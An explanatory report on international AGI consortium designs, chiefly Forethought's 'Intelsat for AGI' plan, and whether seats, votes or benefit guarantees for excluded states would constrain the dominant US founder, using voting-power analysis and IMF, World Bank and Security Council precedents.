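# Can a voice for excluded states constrain the dominant founder of an AGI consortium?

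## What would an AGI consortium offer the states left outside it?

In an AGI consortium, several governments would jointly own or oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Advocates worry that companies and states racing each other to AGI will neglect safety, and that a government that wins the race alone could gain unchecked power. Most states would have no part in founding the consortium, so its designers offer them something in return for their cooperation, such as a seat on a board, votes, cheap access to the technology, a share of the profits or a promise of protection. It is an open question whether such offers would change how the leading state behaves or only make its dominance easier to accept.

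AGI has no agreed definition. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same after his company released GPT-6 Astra. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can do, and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise.

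The founder is the state that dominates the consortium, with the largest vote and the most control over the technology. In Forethought's plan, this is the United States. The partners that set up the project with it are the other founders. Excluded states had no part in founding the consortium and no share in controlling its technology. A state that later receives a seat or some votes still counts as excluded, because the question is what that seat or those votes would be worth to it.

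### Nothing of the kind exists yet

By early December 2026 no group of states had set up an AGI consortium. The closest thing to one was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December, according to the Élysée press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, committed €800 million over five years, and the seven states plan to add 100 million hours a year of processor time on public machines. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reported that the governments were still preparing the legal body that would own the laboratory and meant to open it to other states. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research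 lab* reported that operations were due to start in the second quarter of 2027. The US government is not among the initiators, who present the laboratory as a home for long-term open research rather than a project to build AGI.

Larger groups of governments had agreed on looser arrangements that autumn. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative on "Super Intelligence", but it concerns faster scientific discovery, researchers' access to computing and new ways of funding science (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Such a body would inspect other people's projects rather than own one.

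A joint project was still only under discussion. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees about three proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. One is the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the account relayed in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Under this plan, the leading laboratories would merge, or pass their research through a single international consortium, which would supply its models to participating nations. The account does not mention nations that do not participate.

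### Seats, votes and guarantees

A seat lets a state hear the arguments, object and look for allies within the decision-making body, even if the rules give it no power over the outcome. A vote counts towards the outcome, though a small one may never decide anything. Both are forms of voice, meaning formal ways to influence decisions from within. A benefit guarantee is a promise of access, money or protection without any say in decisions. It could still be worth more to a poor country than a vote, because a government that needs cheap medical AI may care little who chairs the board. But the country would depend on others to honour the guarantee.

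Any of these offers constrains the founder if it leads the founder to act differently than it otherwise would have, and the founder gives something up by doing so.

What the founder gives up matters as much as whether its conduct changes. A founder that consults fifty governments and adopts a good idea from them has changed its conduct but given up nothing it wanted. A founder that would have sold its models abroad for profit anyway loses nothing by promising to sell them. A pledge to respect other states' sovereignty constrains the founder only when it would rather break the pledge.

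An offer can also make the founder's dominance more acceptable to others without changing the founder's conduct. This effect, legitimation, can accompany a constraint or take the place of one. Forethought argues that an international project would be more legitimate than a purely American one and would put greater constraints on the power of any individual country. These two claims need separate evidence.

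The right baseline for judging the offer to excluded states is the same consortium without that offer, not the founder acting alone. The founder might behave better inside a consortium because its founding partners hold it back. Excluded states would gain from that restraint even without seats, votes or guarantees of their own, so much of what makes a consortium attractive does not count in the offer's favour.

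### Forethought's plan: who owns it and who decides

Forethought published its plan in January 2026. The author calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He describes it as work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. But the plan includes exact percentages and a draft treaty in plain English, so a reader can check what it would mean for a particular state.

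Nine countries would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but the author leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later as an ordinary member. He does not propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse.

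A small group of democracies would first form a coalition, then reach an agreement with the United States. Other countries would receive an invitation only after the founders had settled the shares and the voting rule among themselves.

Forethought would give the United States 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, a status that non-members earn by keeping the project's rules. Half of this reserve would be divided equally by country and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to non-founding members, which may be states, companies or individuals. Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies and individuals would get none. Each country's share of the reserve would be small. If 150 countries were in good standing, the equal half would give each about 0.03% of the total equity, and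 a country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5%.

Seats on the board of governors would instead depend on investment, with a representative for every country that accounts for more than 1% of the investment in the project. The author expects the largest training run, the computation that produces an AI model, to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and 1% of that run alone would be $10 billion. A country that held only a share of the reserve would have invested nothing, so on a literal reading it would have no seat.

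A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. This is deliberate. The core idea, as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) puts it, is to give other countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions and to let the United States run the project day to day. In the draft treaty these major decisions are:

- which company or companies receive the contract to develop AGI;
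- constraints on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave, for example to prevent it from being loyal to a single country or person;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run);
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies;
- whether to refuse an applicant that is willing to invest and to keep the rules;
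- whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty and enforcement of the project's agreements.

The plan's main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members for such decisions, while its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, so neither version requires the consent of anyone outside the founding group. To protect against an American takeover, founding governments, but not excluded states, would hold kill switches for the data centres and separate parts of the encrypted model weights.

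### What a non-member gets, and on what terms

The terms for outsiders depend on whether they buy their way in and, if they do not, on whether they keep the rules.

| Status under Forethought's plan | Say in decisions | Money | Technology and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that joins as a non-founding member | Votes in proportion to equity; a seat above 1% of investment | Profit in proportion to investment | As for good standing, and may also buy frontier chips |
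| Non-member in good standing | Unclear | Part of the reserved 10% | May buy access to some models and trade in AI products; receives a sovereignty pledge |
| Non-member not in good standing | None | None | Shut out of AI-related trade |

Some of these benefits are weaker than they look. In the main text, Forethought promises cheap, restricted access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines. The draft treaty drops the word "cheap" and limits access to models that the project has chosen to open up. The right to buy frontier chips is an extra benefit of membership, so non-members would have little prospect of running comparable models at home and would rely on the API. Non-members would also get a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, with no figure or definition of "fair".

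The sovereignty pledge is broader. It rules out using AI, or capabilities that result from it, to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil. This may be the plan's most valuable promise to a small state, since the plan's author thinks that countries shut out of AGI risk total disempowerment. A breach of this promise would also be the hardest to remedy.

All these terms are interim. Final arrangements would follow no later than five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes first, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. Excluded states might therefore have to bargain again when the founder already had the technology.

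In return, a non-member gives up trying to build frontier AI of its own. It must verifiably not have tried, without the project's permission, to train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run). It must also have refrained from cyber attacks and other aggressive action against member countries. Most governments could not afford such a training run, so they give up almost nothing today. They would give up more if the limit were lowered, and the project itself may change the limit as AI changes. Changing it is not listed as a major decision, so it seems the United States could do so with the simple majority it holds.

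Deciding who is in good standing takes two-thirds of the votes, and the draft treaty provides for no outside judge or appeal. It also does not specify whether two-thirds must agree to grant the status or to remove it. The founder, with 52% of the votes, could block either decision by itself. It could keep a rival out if granting the status requires two-thirds, or protect an ally that had broken the rules if removing it does.

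It is unclear whether outsiders in good standing would vote at all. The reserve is a share of equity, and the plan awards votes in proportion to equity and withholds them only from companies and individuals, which suggests that the reserve carries votes. But the draft treaty lists influence over the project's decisions among the benefits only members receive, which suggests that the reserve pays out only money. Forethought's plan therefore offers excluded states guaranteed benefits, possibly a very small vote, and no seat unless they invest.

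The profit share is the guaranteed benefit that comes closest to constraining the founder. If the reserve were divided among the other holders in proportion to their stakes, the United States would own about 58% of the project instead of 52%, so the reserve costs it money, provided that the profits are paid out. The case that the other benefits constrain the founder is weaker. It might well sell model access and AI products abroad for its own profit, and the author's first reason for offering benefits is that they discourage outsiders from stealing model weights, spying, racing or cutting corners on safety. He adds that sharing is fairer and would improve people's lives. A founder moved only by the first reason would offer benefits on terms that suited it, and would have grounds to stop once it no longer needed outsiders' cooperation.

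### An "unrepresentative and unjust" group of founders

The author calls such a restricted membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and he is not happy about it. He accepts it because he thinks it may be the only feasible way to get some meaningful international governance of AGI, when the alternative is a single nation making every decision.

A feasible plan is, above all, one the United States would accept. He gives the country a majority of the equity because it already dominates AI and would most likely continue to do so without an international project. He tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI", and he argues that it demands little of the United States, which would still control the vast majority of what happens. These reasons for Washington to sign are also reasons to doubt that outsiders would notice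 much difference in its conduct.

A good reply to that doubt is that governments in a coalition fear domination by one another, so they will insist on checks that a single state would never impose on itself, and this lowers the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. If the checks work, people in excluded states are safer too, whether or not their governments have a vote. But it would be little comfort to an excluded government that eight others were guarding its interests, and the protection would last only as long as their interests coincided with its own.

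There are also options besides nine founders or one. Forethought considers a global project led by the United Nations, and concedes that it would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. The author prefers the smaller group because he thinks it more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council and less dependent on concessions to authoritarian governments. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and other contributors (2025) favour a UN-centred framework, but for safety and governance rather than for building AGI together. Even if Forethought is right about what Washington would accept, its plan gives no argument for limiting the reserve for most of humanity to 10%.

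### Two designs from 2023

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) had earlier drawn the line between insiders and outsiders differently. It proposed a single secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Countries that signed the treaty would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a set size. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's, and the difference partly reflects how much training runs have grown since.

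The MAGIC proposal suggests that powerful states such as the United States and China might champion the project with a first coalition of supporters, which would commit early to letting every other nation take part. Any state may sign, so none is permanently excluded, and those that sign are guaranteed benefits. The first products are expected to be scientific results such as medical advances, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country, and the proposal calls for members to divide the gains from later, more general systems equitably. A state that refused to sign would have no such guarantee and would face export controls on AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them.

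The design is much less detailed on voice. Hausenloy and colleagues hold that states otherwise sidelined by a technology race could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but they give no voting rule or division of seats. They also favour broad participation in the ban and narrow participation in the most advanced research, and they argue that states would have reason to join even without access to that research. A signatory could therefore be bound by the ban and entitled to benefits, but have no access to the facility and no known vote on what happens there. *Taking control* (2023) took up MAGIC again as the world's only AGI project and promised "democratic oversight" instead, with world leaders and AI experts determining when innovation was safe. It did not specify which leaders, so an excluded state could not tell whether its own would take part.

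MAGIC sets aside the political feasibility of its ban, so it leaves open what the United States would demand for giving up its lead. Forethought's figure of 52% is one answer.

The Frontier AI Collaborative is a less closely related proposal. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes it as one of four possible institutions. It would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI and distributes it, somewhat as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, supports immunisation in low-income countries. It would need no monopoly and has no dominant founder. It would give priority to people whom commercial AI serves badly because the models do not work well in their languages, cost too much or come with too many restrictions.

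A second, more speculative purpose brings the Collaborative closer to Forethought's plan. Membership and access to safe technology could reward countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The benefit would then be conditional, as good standing is, and Ho and colleagues add that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. They describe benefits for outsiders as an aim, without specifying an amount or an entitlement, and they leave open the question of seats and votes. The same paper recommends broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies of a scientific commission on AI, but it makes no such recommendation for the Collaborative, which would control the technology.

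"International Institutions for Advanced AI" argues that poor societies face much deeper obstacles to gaining from AI than a lack of models. They also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology. The paper is unsure whether its proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would do more good than other kinds of development aid. These doubts apply to any guarantee of benefits. A right to buy model access, such as the one in Forethought's draft treaty, would be worth least to countries without the education, infrastructure and businesses to use it.

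## When does a seat or a vote change a decision?

If the reserve in Forethought's plan carries votes, states in good standing would hold 10% of them, but that need not give them 10% of the influence. Voting power is how often a voter's choice decides the result. It can differ greatly from the voter's share of the votes, and some voters with a share have no power at all.

The Banzhaf index is a common measure of voting power. A coalition is any set of voters who might vote yes together, and it wins if it has enough votes to pass a decision. A voter is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter. The mathematicians Kirsch and Langner describe the index as a measure of how often a voter is decisive when every possible outcome has the same weight. With n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different ways, so dividing the number of coalitions in which a voter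 is decisive by 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives the chance that the voter decides the result if everyone else votes at random.

### Luxembourg's single vote

The textbook example is the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, its six governments made many decisions by weighted voting in a Council of Ministers. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. The economist Leech observes that Luxembourg might seem to have done well, since it had a quarter of West Germany's votes despite being a far smaller country.

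The other five states all had even numbers of votes, so together they could cast 10 or 12 in favor but never 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's one vote would have changed the result. Of the 14 winning coalitions, each large state was decisive in ten, Belgium and the Netherlands in six each, and Luxembourg in none.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that textbooks make too much of this result, because the 12-vote rule applied on its own only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. In other cases at least four states also had to agree, so France, West Germany and Italy, which had 12 votes between them, still needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Every state also had a veto until the end of 1965, and a compromise in 1966 gave each an informal veto over matters that touched its vital interests. For most of the period, therefore,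 Luxembourg did not have to rely on its one vote.

Luxembourg also had close allies in Belgium and the Netherlands. Suppose the three settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Each would decide the result in 18.75% of cases. Belgium and the Netherlands each had that much power when they voted separately, so on this measure Luxembourg would go from having no power to having as much as its neighbours, and they would lose none.

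A seat could give a state influence beyond its vote. France began to boycott the Council in 1965, and Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the 1966 meetings that settled the dispute. He kept the governments talking and proposed the compromise on vetoes. The Banzhaf index leaves out this kind of influence because it doesn't measure who drafts proposals or who can persuade the others. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's warning that such measures are "indicators, not predictions". Still, Luxembourg's real protection was its veto, which Forethought's plan doesn't give to excluded states.

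### Four blocs and a two-thirds majority

The shares in Forethought's plan can be treated as the votes of four blocs. The United States has 52 votes, the other founders 15, states in good standing 10, and states that buy their way in 23. Under a simple majority, the United States wins alone and no other bloc is decisive. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes, or 66.7 out of 100, which six coalitions can reach.

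| Winning coalition | Votes | Blocs it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| United States, other founders | 67 | Both |
| United States, buyers | 75 | Both |
| United States, other founders, good standing | 77 | United States, other founders |
| United States, good standing, buyers | 85 | United States, buyers |
| United States, other founders, buyers | 90 | United States |
| All four | 100 | United States |

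The United States is decisive six times, the other founders twice, the buyers twice and the states in good standing never. The states in good standing are in Luxembourg's position. They and the United States together have only 62 votes, too few to win, and any larger coalition that wins with them would also win without them. The buyers have no more power with 23 votes than the other founders have with 15.

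This count follows the draft treaty. In the main text, the extra condition is that six of the nine founders must agree. If the eight founders other than the United States vote as one bloc, nothing can pass under that condition without them. They and the United States already have 67 votes, so the buyers' power also falls to zero. A government thinking of investing billions of dollars would need to know which rule applied, because its bloc would be as powerful as the founding partners under the draft treaty but powerless under the main text.

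### When the founders disagree

These zeros depend on the eight smaller founders voting together. The nine founders clear the two-thirds mark by only a third of a vote. The plan does not divide the 15% among the eight. If they hold equal shares of 1.875 and one dissents, the remaining founders have 65.1 votes, about a vote and a half short, and either outside bloc could make up the difference.

If each founder votes separately and each of the two outside blocs still votes as a unit, there are 11 voters. Under the main text's rule, 280 coalitions win, and the bloc in good standing is decisive in 92 of them. Under the draft treaty's rule, 732 coalitions win, and the same bloc is decisive in 218. The table converts these counts into the chance that each voter would decide the result if the other ten voted at random.

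| Voter | Main text (two-thirds of votes and of founders) | Draft treaty (two-thirds of votes) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | 71% |
| Each other founder | 10% | 2% |
| States in good standing, as a bloc | 9% | 21% |
| Buyers, as a bloc | 9% | 29% |

Under the main text, a founder with less than 2% of the votes has slightly more power than the whole bloc of states in good standing, which has 10%, because the founder also counts as one of the nine founders. Leaving the condition on founders out of the treaty would take away most of the small founders' power and more than double that of the states in good standing. These figures assume that members vote at random, so they are not forecasts. Canada and the United Kingdom would not vote at random on an American proposal, and the more reliably the partners side with the United States, the closer the outsiders' power comes to zero.

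Votes for excluded states could force the United States to make concessions, even though those votes have no power in the four-bloc count. Suppose the reserve paid out money but carried no votes, while the buyers kept theirs. A major decision would then need two-thirds of 90 votes, or 60, and the United States and any five partners would have 61.4, enough to pass it without any outsiders. If the reserve did carry votes, the same six founders would be 5.3 votes short, and the United States would have to win over either all of its remaining partners or some states outside the founding group.

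The United States might not have to concede much to get the votes it needs. If only one partner dissented, it would need about 15% of the outsiders' 33 votes, so it could seek support from the states that wanted the least in return. The outsiders include well over a hundred governments, which are unlikely to act as one bloc, and the less they act together, the easier it is to replace any of them.

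Voting together would not remove every limit on the excluded states' power. In every version, nothing passes without the United States, so they could at most help to block something it wanted. They could not make it release a model they needed or punish a breach it preferred to overlook. Blocking takes more than a third of the votes, and the excluded states together have 33%, so they would also need at least one founder on their side. Their votes are decisive only when one or more founding partners have voted no. If they then sided with the United States, they would help it override the partners whose caution may be the excluded states' best protection.

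### Shares without votes

Forethought's plan does not specify whether equity without a vote counts towards the total. This matters because some of the 23% set aside for buyers may be unsold or held by companies, which have no votes. If non-voting equity counts, the United States still needs other members' votes to reach two-thirds of 100. If only voting equity counts and no state has yet bought any of the 23%, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, it could then settle every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty.

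A seat or a vote for excluded states would matter most at the beginning. The project might choose the company that develops AGI, and set the first constraints on how the AI should behave, before many states had bought in. Under the main text, the United States would still need support from five other founders, but not from any outsiders.

States would have to buy only slightly more than one of the 23 percentage points to bring the United States below two-thirds. If they buy more than that but no more than 16 points, the United States and the states in good standing together have two-thirds of the voting equity, and the reserve becomes decisive in one of the seven winning coalitions under the draft treaty's rule. If they buy more than 16, the reserve's power in the four-bloc count returns to zero. A poor country's vote could therefore gain and then lose its value because of other governments'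 share purchases, which it could not control.

All of this assumes that the reserve carries votes. If it carries none, a state in good standing has no voting power under any rule, and the American share before any state buys in is 52 of 67 votes, or 78%.

### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, has used weighted voting since it was founded in 1944. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, which is based largely on the size of its economy and also sets its financial contribution. The United States has 17.42% of the quotas and 16.49% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026). Amendments and changes to quotas require 85% of the votes. The other members together have 83.5%, so they cannot reach 85% without the United States. Forethought's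 *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that no other country has a veto of its own.

Because the United States holds a veto at the IMF, its domestic politics can delay reforms that the governors have already agreed. In December 2010 the governors agreed to double the quotas and to move more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing economies. The US Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015, so countries that had been promised a larger voice waited five years for it. The reform took effect in January 2016, and the United States kept its veto.

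The next large increase has run into the same obstacle. In December 2023 the governors proposed raising all quotas by 50% and gave members until November 2024 to consent, according to the IMF. This time the proposal left voting shares unchanged, so no country would gain power relative to others (Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*). The Trump administration supported it, but the spending bill that Congress passed in March 2026 left it out, as the journalist Lawder reported. A month later the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said she was optimistic that Congress would approve it that year (Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026)). In May the IMF's board extended the deadline again, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). An extension takes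 only a majority of the votes cast, so the board could give members more time to consent, but it could not bring the increase into effect itself.

The World Bank has had similar trouble reforming its shareholding. It has been trying since 2008, yet Vestergaard and Wade find that China, India and Indonesia still have far fewer votes than the size of their economies would warrant. The founders of an AGI consortium might promise to revise its shares later, but those who gained from the first division would have a say in any revision.

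A high threshold can protect weaker members as well as the strongest. At the IMF, for example, changing quotas takes 85% of the votes, so any group with more than 15% can block a change. Under the same rule, the states in good standing in Forethought's plan would be decisive in one of the three winning coalitions, and the buyers could block a major decision alone. Excluded states would do better under this rule than under a two-thirds majority. But more governments could hold up decisions that everyone else wanted, and the United States would keep its veto.

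Formal votes are rare on the IMF's and World Bank's boards, which try to work by consensus. This gives the United States room for informal influence, even though consensus might seem to favour small states. Most small states share a seat, combining to elect one director. World Bank directors cannot split their votes, so when a state disagrees with the rest of its group, its director casts its votes for the other side. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, complains in *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) that small island states often share a director with much larger middle-income economies, whereas Japan has its own. Forethought's plan has no provision for shared seats, so most states in good standing would have even less than a shared seat.

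### What a seat earns

The United Nations Security Council illustrates how little power a vote can carry. It has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten temporary members that serve for two years. A resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members, so there are 848 possible winning coalitions. Each permanent member is decisive in all of them, and each temporary member in 84. The gap is wider on the Shapley–Shubik index, which treats all sizes of coalition as equally likely and gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power and each temporary member less than 0.2%.

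Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that the United States courts temporary members even though they have so little power. They compared the American economic and military aid that developing countries received while on the Council with what the same countries received in other years between 1946 and 2001, allowing for worldwide changes and regional trends. On average, aid rose by 59% when a country joined, though this estimate is only weakly statistically significant.

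Countries that are becoming more prominent might both win seats and attract aid, so a rise in aid does not prove that anyone is paying for votes. To test this, Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received nearly 170% more American aid in the third of years with the most mentions, and almost no extra aid in the third with the fewest. A government that campaigns for a seat years ahead cannot know whether its term will coincide with a war. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected and fell back to about its old level after the country left, which is hard to explain if donors had just become more aware of its needs. A typical developing country on the Council gained about $16 million from the United States, or $45 million in an important year.

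Money also came through international bodies. Aid from UN agencies rose by 53% in important years, and the clearest increase was at UNICEF, the children's fund, whose heads had all been American since 1947. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009), which studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that the World Bank approved more projects for temporary members, but found no effect on the size of loans.

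Unlike these studies, *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) looked at how members voted, using records of 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. Developing countries that voted with the United States every time in a given year received 42% more American aid, and their IMF and World Bank loans were each 51% larger. Countries that disagreed even once had no significant increase. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans.

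The United States also tends to reward friendly governments directly and less friendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, apparently because American voters are less likely to notice help given that way. Ecuador's president in 1991 and 1992 was critical of Washington, but his country voted for 12 resolutions on Iraq that the United States supported and abstained on two others. American aid fell in those years, but Ecuador's World Bank loans rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990 and were $173 million in 1991. Dreher, Lang and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between countries could explain part of the overall pattern. A government that always agrees with the United States may do so for reasons unrelated to any reward.

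Developing countries with a seat on the World Bank's board could also expect more than double the funding, according to *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker, 2010). The board approves the Bank's major decisions, so a director is more directly involved in funding than a temporary member of the Security Council is, and the extra money need not be an American payment for a vote. The extra funding does little for countries without a seat, and most of the Bank's members rarely or never have one.

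### Restraint or payment?

Votes have some value, since the United States pays for them, but paying for a vote leaves the decision as the United States wanted it. The government that receives $45 million is better off, and perhaps its people are too. Other excluded states get nothing from the payment and may have to live with the decision. Payments of this size would be trivial for a founder planning a $1 trillion training run.

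The United States pays for votes it often does not need, probably because it wants approval as well as a majority. Dreher, Lang and colleagues cite research finding that a unanimous Council resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A temporary member's vote can therefore be valuable for the legitimacy it adds, even when the resolution would pass without it. For the same reason, the founder of an AGI consortium that could already win with 67% might still pay for more votes so that it could say a hundred governments had supported it.

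These studies may miss most of the restraint that seats produce, because governments seldom propose what they expect to lose. Of the 2,530 decisions, only 41 failed for lack of votes, while permanent members vetoed 230. The United States may have softened or dropped many drafts after hearing from temporary members, and voting records would not show it. Similarly, Kuziemko and Werker note that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, so they measured payments rather than the effect of payments on votes.

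This objection is fair, and the evidence does not settle how often such quiet restraint occurs. The best-known case suggests that it can fail when it matters most. In 2003 the United States sought a UN Security Council resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq and reportedly promised temporary members large rewards for their support. The resolution never came to a vote, and the United States invaded without the Council's approval. The lack of approval made the war harder to justify but did not prevent it, even though some permanent members also objected.

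A state can also lose benefits because of how it votes. Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the first Gulf War, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen. A state in good standing would have more to lose than Yemen did, because all its benefits, and its vote if it had one, would depend on that status. Voting against the United States is not a ground for losing good standing under the draft treaty, but the nine founders have enough votes to take the status away.

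## Why would a dominant state accept limits at all?

No state had ever come out of a great war as dominant as the United States was in 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and several alliances in Asia, which gave other governments some say. It could instead have used its strength to win each dispute as it arose, or withdrawn from world affairs. Theories of why a dominant state would accept such limits disagree about how much it really gives up, and therefore about what a seat in an AGI consortium would be worth to an excluded state.

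### Giving up power now to keep an advantage later

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes the winner of a great war as gaining a windfall of power. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or turn its lead into a lasting order that they willingly support. The third option is difficult because the weaker states fear the other two. A government that expects domination will resist or look for other protectors, and one that expects to be abandoned has little reason to commit itself.

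The leading state can calm these fears by accepting common rules and institutions that limit its own freedom of action. In return, the others commit themselves to arrangements that suit it. The leading state gives up some immediate gains for longer-lasting ones. When Jervis, Nau and Schweller debated the book in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), Nau picked out two passages that explain why this can be a good trade. A victor's power is likely to decline, so rules made at its peak can preserve its advantages after it can no longer impose them. And if others accept the order as legitimate, the leading state has less need to coerce them.

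The weaker states get what Ikenberry calls limits on the returns to power. The losers of an election in a constitutional democracy can accept defeat because they keep their rights and may win next time. International institutions could give weaker states similar assurance if they stopped the leading state from making a temporary advantage permanent. In the American case, weaker states also gained "voice opportunities" because US politics was open enough for foreign governments to see decisions coming and argue against them.

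Ikenberry thinks two conditions make the bargain more likely. The first is a large gap in power, because a very strong state is better able to trade some restraint for lasting agreements, and weaker states are more eager to get that restraint in writing. The second is democracy, because democracies can make commitments that others believe. After the Napoleonic wars, Britain's allies were mostly autocracies, and a proposed security guarantee failed mainly because they could not bind themselves. A bargain was possible in 1919, but Ikenberry argues that Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and clumsy use of American power helped to defeat it. The 1945 settlement among the industrial democracies comes closest to his model, though he says that no settlement fits it fully. He also acknowledges that the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible.

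An AGI consortium would seem to meet both conditions, since the gap in power would be large and the founders in Forethought's plan are democracies. It is less clear that the dominant founder would expect to decline. A founder that expects AGI to widen its lead has no decline to insure against. Ikenberry wonders why weak states in 1945 did not wait for American power to fade so they could get a better deal. With AGI, the founder might instead have reason to wait, because it could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. It would have more reason to sign early if it feared that a rival might build AGI first.

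Ikenberry's argument can explain why the United States would reassure Germany or Japan by letting them share in major decisions, but it gives less reason to expect a vote for an excluded state such as Bolivia. His main evidence comes from relations between the United States, Western Europe and Japan, whose cooperation Washington wanted. Their counterparts in Forethought's plan are the eight other founders, some of which are essential to the supply of chips.

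### Do the limits hold when they matter?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions limit a dominant state's power. He argued that an institution is either a tool that strong states can use to bind weaker ones, or independent of strong states and unable to bind them. His test is whether an institution makes a powerful state do something it would not otherwise do. This report uses "constraint" in a similar sense, but also requires that the founder give something up.

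Schweller instead attributes the long peace among the industrial democracies to shared goals and trust. In his view, these kept America's allies from turning against it after the Cold War, and their institutions lasted because that trust already existed. He adds that the United States hardly behaved like a state tied down by rules in those years, when it pressed for a larger NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans. If he is right, a seat in the consortium would do little to reassure governments that did not already trust the founder.

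Robert Jervis, who defended the role of institutions in the 2002 letters, conceded that an institution will not stop a major power at the point of decision if that power's leaders believe their interests require them to break the rules. He argued that institutions have more effect earlier, by changing what leaders want and what they are able to do. Officials get used to working through institutions, and interest groups and government departments come to depend on them. Institutions also affect which capabilities a state has when a crisis comes, and this effect is the most useful one for an AGI consortium.

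Jervis gives the example of chemical weapons, which Britain, Germany and the United States did not use against one another in the Second World War. This was partly because their armed forces disliked the weapons and had neglected them before the war, which made them a less attractive option for leaders once it began. He also cites West Germany, which did without nuclear weapons largely because NATO met many of its needs for security and status.

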